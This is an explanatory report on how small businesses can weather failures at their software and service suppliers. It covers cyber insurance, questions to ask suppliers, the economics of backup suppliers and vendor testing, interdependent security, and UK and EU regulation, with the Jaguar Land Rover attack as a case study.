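A cyber policy usually pays for specialists to deal with an attack, for restoring data, for claims from people whose data criminals stole, and for income lost while systems are down. Cover for a supplier's failure, which insurers call dependent business interruption, is often a separate item with a lower limit. Some insurers pay only if an attacker caused the supplier's failure, so the customer may have to add "system failure" cover for a faulty update like CrowdStrike's. Some also cover only direct suppliers or those named in the policy. A limit to direct suppliers could exclude a failure like the one at Coop, whose tills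 stopped working because of a problem at a supplier's supplier.

Most policies have a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours, before they cover lost income. If the café's till fails for a 10-hour trading day and the waiting period is 8 hours, the insurer counts only the last two hours, or 240 in lost income. The café would receive nothing if its excess, the part of each claim that the customer pays, were 250. Most of the hospital disruptions that Tully and colleagues timed in July 2024 were shorter than an 8-hour waiting period.

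Insurance pays out much more after a long failure. A clinic that loses 1,200 for each day it can't work would lose 24,000 over 20 days, roughly the time that CTS needed. If the policy leaves out only the first day, the insurer pays 22,800. A policy that costs 500 a year breaks even if the yearly chance of such a failure is about 2%, or at a lower chance if it also covers fraud or stolen records.

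Insurers are wary of failures that affect thousands of customers at once, because they would have to pay all those claims together. Many policies exclude failures of electricity, phone and internet networks. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Chubb, one of the largest insurers, sells policies with a separate payout limit for widespread events. A policy may therefore pay least in a widespread failure, which can also disable the owner's fallbacks.

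Insurers also ask about security measures before they sell a policy, and a wrong answer can lead to the policy being cancelled. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer it had insured. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the company used it only to protect the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An owner should fill in the insurer's form with whoever runs the computers, and keep a copy of the answers.

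It is hard to know how many businesses have cyber insurance because owners often don't know what their general business policy covers. In the British government's 2025 breaches survey, 45% of all businesses and 62% of those with 10 to 49 staff said they had some insurance against cyber risks, but fewer than one in ten businesses had a specific cyber policy. British insurers paid £197 million in cyber claims in 2024, more than three times the previous year's total, according to the Association of British Insurers. That figure covers firms of all sizes, and there seem to be no public figures on how often insurers pay small firms for a supplier's outage.

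Insurance seems to cover a minority of the losses from large failures. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud outages, estimated that the biggest American companies had insured only 10% to 20% of what they lost in the CrowdStrike failure. An insurance data company classed the Change attack as a catastrophe, meaning it expected insured losses above $250 million, but the Office of Financial Research expected most businesses' losses to be uninsured.

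The practical help that comes with an insurance policy may be worth more to a small firm than the payout. During the CTS attack, the Law Society's *CTS cyber incident* told solicitors to check whether their insurer had a business support line. Owners who already have a policy can look up the number for any such line now and add it to their printed contact list. A café with a few weeks' reserves and little customer data can reasonably go without cyber insurance, but a clinic has more to lose from a theft of patient records.

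### What to ask a supplier

The Law Gazette concluded from the CTS attack that law firms need to check suppliers before signing contracts with them. A small customer can't verify most of what a supplier says in response to its questions, but it is a bad sign if the supplier can't answer them at all.

1. What was your longest outage in the past three years, and what did you change afterwards?
2. Which cloud company do you run on, and what would still work if it failed?
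3. Do you keep a backup that your own network can't reach, and when did you last restore from it?
4. Does every remote login to your systems need a second proof, including logins to old systems?
5. How will you contact me if your email and website are down?
6. Can I download all my data myself, and for how long after I leave?
7. Does the contract stop me from using another supplier as well?

Change Healthcare's customers would have had reason to ask about backups and communication during an outage. In the American Medical Association's April survey, 84% of respondents said they were getting either no information or wrong information about when services would return.

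### When a second supplier is worth its cost

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) uses confidential records to study how banks coped when an attack lasting several days took a shared technology supplier offline. More than 50 American banks relied on the supplier to send payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. None kept a second supplier, because the systems were expensive and didn't work together. Instead, the banks typed payments into a website or read them out over the phone, where they could usually make three payments per call.

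On the first day, the banks sent 46% less by value than they otherwise would have, according to a model that compares them with banks that didn't use the supplier. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) conclude that the fallbacks more than halved the damage, because without them the banks would have sent nothing. The raw drop was larger, with the value of payments 72% lower than on the same day a week earlier. By either measure, these cheap manual methods saved a good part of the payments. They worked only for banks that had registered for them and whose staff knew the passwords. On the first day, 74% of the banks sent any payments, compared with 93% normally, and Kotidis and Schreft found that large banks did better.

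A second supplier is worth most to a small firm when a failure destroys income instead of delaying it. Suppose a medical practice bills 40,000 a month through one claims service, and the service fails for two months. Insurers still owe the practice the 80,000. If it borrows to cover the gap and repays the loan over the next two months, it owes an average of 40,000 for four months. At 14% a year, the interest is about 1,900. Late claims that insurers refuse might cost another 2,400, and overtime 10,000, for a total of about 14,300.

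One doctor in the AMA's March survey put the cost of setting up a backup clearinghouse at about $10,000. Spread over five years, that is $2,000 a year, so the practice would break even if a two-month failure happened about once every seven years, assuming the backup prevented the whole loss. It would probably prevent less, because some insurers would accept claims only through the failed service. Practising with paper claims and agreeing a credit line cost much less and should come first. But if the practice couldn't borrow and would lose $200,000 by closing, the backup would be worth buying even if the chance of such a failure were only 1% a year.

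A second supplier is much easier to justify for a café, because its customers mostly don't come back later to buy the coffee they missed, and a spare card reader costs about 60 a year.

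## What vendors and governments would have to do

A spare card reader or a box of order pads limits what a café loses when a vendor's software fails, but it doesn't make the failure less likely. Usually only the vendor can reduce that risk, and it may have little reason to, because its customers bear most of the loss.

### Why vendors do too little

In the earlier example, 10,000 cafés each pay a vendor 60 a month for till software. Suppose the software has a 10% chance each year of failing for a whole trading day, which would cost the cafés 12 million in total. The vendor could halve that chance by spending 200,000 a year on better testing, saving the cafés an expected 600,000 a year (5% of 12 million), three times the cost of the testing.

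The vendor would save much less. On terms like Microsoft's, it would owe each café a credit of 30 after such a failure, or 300,000 in all. If a tenth of the cafés also left, it would lose another 720,000 in yearly fees. Cutting the chance of this 1.02 million loss by 5 percentage points is worth 51,000 a year, so the vendor has no financial reason to spend 200,000.

The cafés would gain by each paying an extra 20 a year for the testing. But they can't read the vendor's code or watch its tests, so until the next failure they couldn't tell whether the vendor had done the testing or had taken the money and changed nothing. They can't repair the fault themselves, either.

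Concentration makes a software failure worse because all the cafés lose their tills on the same day and the alternatives fill up. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) gives an example from outside software. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through British supermarkets, so a failure at one of them sends many shoppers to the other eight.

### Interdependent security

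Customers can also leave each other exposed. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk depends partly on what others do. In their first example, an airline that checks its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

For example, a clinic and a pharmacy connect their computers to share prescriptions. Without protection, each has a 20% chance a year of being attacked directly, and an attack costs 10,000. Half of the attacks on an unprotected firm spread to its partner, which adds a 10% chance a year that the partner is attacked. Protection costs 1,900 a year and stops every direct attack, but not one that arrives through the partner. For simplicity, the example assumes that a second attack in the same year does no further harm.

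| The clinic's expected cost per year | Pharmacy protected | Pharmacy unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic buys protection | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| Clinic doesn't | 2,000 | 2,800 |

The 2,900 is the price of protection plus the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing 10,000. The 2,800 comes from a 28% chance of at least one attack (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

Protecting itself saves the clinic 100 if the pharmacy does the same, but leaves it 100 worse off if the pharmacy doesn't. The pharmacy faces the same choice, so two outcomes are stable. Either both protect themselves and each pays 1,900, or neither does and each expects to lose 2,800. If neither is protected, the first to protect itself loses money unless the other follows.

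Protection becomes less valuable as the number of unprotected partners rises. It is worth 2,000 to the clinic when every partner is protected, and 2,000 × 0.9ⁿ when n of them aren't. With 20 unprotected partners, that is about 243. Kunreuther and Heal show that in some situations the incentive to protect falls towards zero.

A small subsidy can be enough to get both firms to buy protection. If the government paid the clinic slightly more than 100 towards its protection, the clinic would buy it whatever the pharmacy did. The pharmacy would then find protection worth buying without help, and each firm's expected cost would fall by 900. This is a reason to subsidise or require security in small firms, even when the firms have decided it isn't worth the money. Real owners don't know these odds, though, and real firms differ in size and in how many partners they could infect.

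### Where individual measures do well

The model covers protection that keeps attackers out. A backup instead reduces the loss however the attack got in, so it is worth more when others are careless. If a backup would halve the clinic's loss, it saves an expected 1,000 a year when the pharmacy is protected and 1,400 when it isn't.

Fallbacks also compare fairly well with action at the source. If all 10,000 cafés bought order pads for 30 a year, they would spend 300,000 and save half of each lost day, worth an expected 600,000 a year. The vendor's testing would save the same amount for 200,000 and protect owners who would never buy the pads. But the pads also help when the broadband fails, and an owner can buy them immediately without anyone's permission.

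A clinic can do little to stop someone from stealing its patient records from a vendor, other than sending the vendor fewer of them. The argument that individual measures address the smaller part of the problem is therefore strong for data theft but much weaker for short outages.

A small firm that left the big vendors would usually be less safe, because it would have to install urgent fixes itself, such as October's PHP patches. Most of the measures below therefore put duties on large vendors without limiting their size.

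### Who has to prepare

On 22 October 2026 the British government launched Be Ready, a three-year campaign aimed at households. Its core advice is to prepare for three days of disruption (Cabinet Office, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared*, 2026). It encourages people to keep some food and bottled water and, if they qualify, to join the Priority Services Register, a free service that tells utility companies who may need extra help. The main example is severe weather, but the advice also covers loss of phones and internet. The government argues that people who prepare take pressure off the emergency services, which can then help those who couldn't prepare.

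American advocates of civil defence make a similar argument. MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* reports on a December 2024 exercise in which more than 200 people from 70 organisations worked through a long cyber conflict. It warns that agreements to share crews and equipment may fail when every region is in trouble, and calls for more self-reliance among the public. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by a retired American officer, goes further and describes preparing as each individual's duty. It proposes encouraging households to get generators, solar panels and wall batteries, which cost thousands.

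Karen Renaud and colleagues argued in 2018 that governments give people advice on cyber security and then leave them to face the consequences alone. The British timetable gives this argument some support. Households got their advice in October 2026, but suppliers are unlikely to face enforcement of the main new security law before 2028. Preparing is also easier for people with spare money and cupboard space. The campaign partly addresses this, since many of its steps are free and charities that work with food bank users helped to shape it.

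Asking households to prepare needn't excuse vendors. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants every citizen to understand their responsibility, but it also wants legal duties for businesses that the country can't do without (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). It seems fair to ask people to do things that take little money or effort and that nobody else can do for them. That includes keeping a week's tablets at home, but not checking how the pharmacy's software vendor tests its updates.

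### Measures that act at the source

| Measure | Who has to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of updates | Vendors | Mostly voluntary; several vendors adopted it after a failure |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of devices and software | Reporting duties since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
| EU Data Act | Cloud companies and online software vendors | Switching rights since September 2025; switching fees end in January 2027 |
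| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Managed service providers, data centres and others | Still in Parliament |
| Oversight of banks' suppliers | Financial regulators and large technology companies | The EU named 19 companies in November 2025 |
| Money for open-source software | Governments and the companies that use it | Small and mostly voluntary |
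| Free or cheap help for small organisations | Governments, universities, volunteers | Running, but small |

Most of these are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduce failures.

### Staged release

CrowdStrike began releasing its data files in stages after its 2024 failure. In November 2025, Cloudflare had a failure when a faulty file reached its whole network within minutes. On 5 December, it changed a setting while trying to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. That change also went everywhere at once, and for about 25 minutes it broke roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. After this second failure, the company made gradual release of such settings a priority.

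Powerful vendors can require other vendors to release updates carefully. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft began requiring the security companies in its Windows partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them for problems. This probably protects a café with a Windows laptop more than anything the café could write into a contract.

Staged release catches common faults better than rare ones. Suppose a vendor first sends an update to 1,000 machines. If a fault crashes one machine in 500, the chance of seeing a crash is about 86% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If it crashes one in 50,000, the chance is about 2%. The defect behind Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 caused trouble only when maintenance, extra traffic and a busy period coincided, so a small first group might well have gone months without triggering it.

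Staging also delays urgent fixes, which gives attackers longer to exploit a flaw they are already using. A vendor can shorten the stages for these fixes without dropping them. Cloudflare was in a hurry on 5 December, but testing the change for even a few minutes on a small part of its network would probably have revealed the mistake.

### European rules

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software in them, from routers to office programs. Makers must tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Later they will also have to provide free security updates, usually for at least five years, and tell buyers when support ends. A household would then know how long a new router would get security updates. The update duties won't cover routers that people already own, because they apply only to products that reach the market once the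 duties take effect. Most services that run purely online fall under other rules.

The Act requires makers to distribute security fixes without delay. It doesn't call for releasing them in stages, so it puts more pressure on makers to be fast than to be careful. That could be a problem if hurried patches become a common cause of outages.

The Data Act gives customers of cloud services, including online software, the right to leave with at most two months' notice. The vendor then normally has 30 days to complete the move and must keep the data available for at least another 30 days. With the full notice period, leaving may take three months.

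Easier switching could still make vendors more careful. If half of the 10,000 cafés left after a failure instead of a tenth, the vendor would lose 3.6 million a year in fees and 300,000 in credits. Cutting the chance of such a failure by 5 percentage points would then be worth 195,000 a year, almost enough to pay for the testing. Nobody seems to have counted how many small firms have used the right.

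The Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and lets people claim compensation from the maker for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving negligence. A family might have a claim if a defective program destroyed their photos, but a café could not claim for a day's lost takings because the rules protect individuals and don't cover lost income alone.

Britain may go further. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the October budget promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable. The promise is one bullet point in 166 pages, and it leaves open whether ministers want to let customers sue, set fixed duties for vendors, or both.

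Under full liability, the vendor in the till example would have to repay every café's loss. It would then spend the 200,000 on testing, because that would cut its expected bill from 1.2 million to 600,000. To cover both the testing and the claims, it would need to charge the cafés 800,000 more a year, or 80 each, but each café would avoid an expected loss of 120. A single failure would still cost the vendor more than a year's income at once, and insurers are wary of covering that kind of loss. Without a limit on claims, full liability might leave only the largest vendors in business.

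### The British Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend Britain's existing security rules for essential services to more organisations, including managed service providers, data centres and suppliers that regulators designate as critical (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). It would not cover small managed service providers unless a regulator designated them, so the two-person firm that looks after a clinic's laptops would usually fall outside it.

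Under the reporting duties described in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a provider would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what happened. If a provider discovered an attack at nine on a Monday and used all the time allowed, its customers might hear nothing official until Thursday. That would be soon enough to change stolen passwords or warn patients, but far too late for a café that can manage without its till for only an hour.

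Customers may not believe a vendor's warning. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Real warnings, like fake ones, often ask people to change a password. A vendor could reduce the problem by telling customers in advance where on its website they can check whether a warning is real.

The Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November 2026, and the Lords return to it on 7 December. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that the Lords defeated the government twice in October, once to demand regular reviews of whether the law works. The Lords committee on resilience thinks the Bill would set a useful minimum but is too narrow, and wants regulators to have enough staff to enforce it.

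*UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that enforcement is unlikely before 2028, although the main provisions were ready in 2022. Ransomware proposals that have also waited since 2024 would require all victims to report attacks and to get a licence before paying a ransom, and would ban payment by operators of critical infrastructure. These rules fit Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning, because each payment helps one victim but funds attacks on others. Mandatory reporting would also give researchers a far better count of small victims than police files do. Ministers expect to bring the proposals forward in 2027.

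In the meantime Britain relies on voluntary promises. Organisations that sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge promise to discuss security at board level, use a free warning service and encourage their suppliers to get the Cyber Essentials certificate, but nobody enforces this. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) reports that 60 organisations had signed by July, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) reports over 230 by November. The government also has a voluntary code of practice for software vendors. Careful companies are the most likely to sign such commitments, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much has changed.

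### Suppliers to banks

Financial regulators supervise shared suppliers more directly than most other regulators do. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act lets them inspect technology companies that many banks depend on, and fine those that refuse to cooperate. Their first list of 19 such companies includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list, published on 18 November 2025, does not include Cloudflare, which had a three-hour failure that day.

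Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but a year later the Treasury hadn't named any company to be supervised under them. MPs had asked why after the AWS failure of October 2025, which disrupted several British banks. Supervision can reveal a missing backup or an untested recovery plan, but the banks still depend on the same few cloud providers. The Nordic offline card schemes are meant to keep card payments working when the connection to the banks fails.

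Oversight is looser in the United States. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says that private companies own most critical infrastructure and, with some exceptions, don't have to cooperate with the government. It recommends sharing more information about attacks. But some of the networks for sharing it have lost funding and now charge for membership, which shuts out the small organisations that need them most. Evidence on the networks' value is mixed, according to a Congressional Research Service report that CSIS cites.

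### Paying for shared software

Vendors build many of their products on open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free. The PHP language is one example. Whittaker reports that the foundation behind it is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors, and that big technology companies don't pay for their share of the use. According to a Reuters headline that Whittaker links to, the foundation has one full-time employee.

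This is another case of interdependent security. If 10 million websites each gave €0.20 a year, the foundation would have €2 million, enough for perhaps 20 developers. But a site gets the same software whether or not it pays. A government, or a few large users acting together, can get round this by paying for everyone. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has put more than €20 million into shared software since 2022.

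OpenSSL, which encrypts the traffic of a large share of websites, is the best-known test of such funding. The project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a severe flaw, Heartbleed, in 2014. Technology companies then pledged roughly $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. James Walden studied OpenSSL's code before and after Heartbleed and found in 2020 that the code had become simpler and the project's security practices better. Money and attention arrived together, so the study can't separate their effects, but there isn't yet this much evidence that any of the new laws work.

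### Free help for small organisations

In November 2026 Britain cut the price of Cyber Essentials by 75% for small and medium-sized firms, which now pay between £80 and £125 plus tax. Firms that supply a signatory of the pledge may get the certificate free, and some may also get an adviser. Kunreuther and Heal's model supports subsidies like this one, although the evidence that the certificate reduces attacks is weaker than the government claims.

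*BT teams up with tech industry big hitters* (Kelly, 2026) describes Cyber Prepared UK, a scheme by the phone company BT whose backers include Microsoft and CrowdStrike. BT promises more than 100,000 hours of training by the end of 2028, or about a minute for each of Britain's roughly 5.5 million small businesses. The courses can help those who take them, but the results of phishing training in the Californian hospital trial give reason to expect modest effects.

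Some American universities run cyber clinics, where supervised students check a small organisation's security for free. Nurjahan and colleagues studied one such clinic but don't report how many weaknesses its client firms later fixed. Several states, including Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, also have volunteer teams that help public bodies after an attack. Small organisations that can get such help should take it, though a volunteer team couldn't help everyone if a failure hit thousands of organisations on one day.

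### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shows how a government can help afterwards. JLR shut down its systems at the start of September 2025, and its British factories made no cars for more than five weeks. The company supports about 34,000 British jobs directly and another 120,000 in its supply chain, according to the ministerial statement *Jaguar Land Rover* (McDonald, 2025).

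The small firms that make its seats, brackets and wiring had working computers and sound backups, but no orders. In late September, MPs reported that some smaller suppliers had perhaps a week's cash left. Chambers of commerce in the West Midlands surveyed firms that autumn and received fewer than 100 replies. About three quarters of the firms said the attack had hurt them, and roughly one in seven had started making people redundant. Firms in trouble were more likely to reply, so the shares across the region were probably lower.

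The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades cyberattacks by cost, estimated that the attack on JLR cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and that more than 5,000 organisations lost money. The cost estimate comes from a model and depends on how quickly production recovered. Unlike the till vendor in the example, JLR bore more than half of the loss itself, so it had a strong reason to prevent the attack. Other firms still bore the rest, though they could have done nothing about JLR's security.

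On 28 September the government announced a loan guarantee. Leggett (2025), in *UK Government gives Jaguar Land Rover £1.5 billion loan guarantee*, explains that a commercial lender would provide up to £1.5 billion, which JLR would repay over five years. UK Export Finance, a government agency, promised to cover part of the lender's loss if JLR failed to repay. Because the guarantee protected the lender and the money went to JLR, suppliers would benefit only to the extent that JLR passed the money on.

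JLR set up a financing scheme for suppliers that met its conditions. According to Westminster Brief, the minister told MPs at the end of October that small businesses were now getting support through it, but that there was more to do. A day later the Business and Trade Sub-Committee, in its *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to Government financial support* (2025), asked how much of the loan JLR had drawn, how ministers would judge success, and why they had chosen a guarantee over direct help for suppliers further down the chain. A firm that sells bolts to a seat maker has no contract with JLR and may not have qualified for any support. There seems to be no public figure for how much reached such firms.

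The government could arrange the guarantee within weeks, it costs taxpayers nothing unless JLR defaults, and JLR already knew whom it owed. If the whole £1.5 billion had reached the supply chain, it would have come to £12,500 for each of the 120,000 jobs, or several months' pay. But JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance when the attack came, and other large companies may now expect a similar rescue.

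A small supplier that has ten staff, pays 6,000 a week in wages and sells mainly to one customer needs 30,000 in cash or agreed credit to cover wages through a five-week halt. It can also ask that customer in advance whether it would pay outstanding invoices early if the customer's systems failed.
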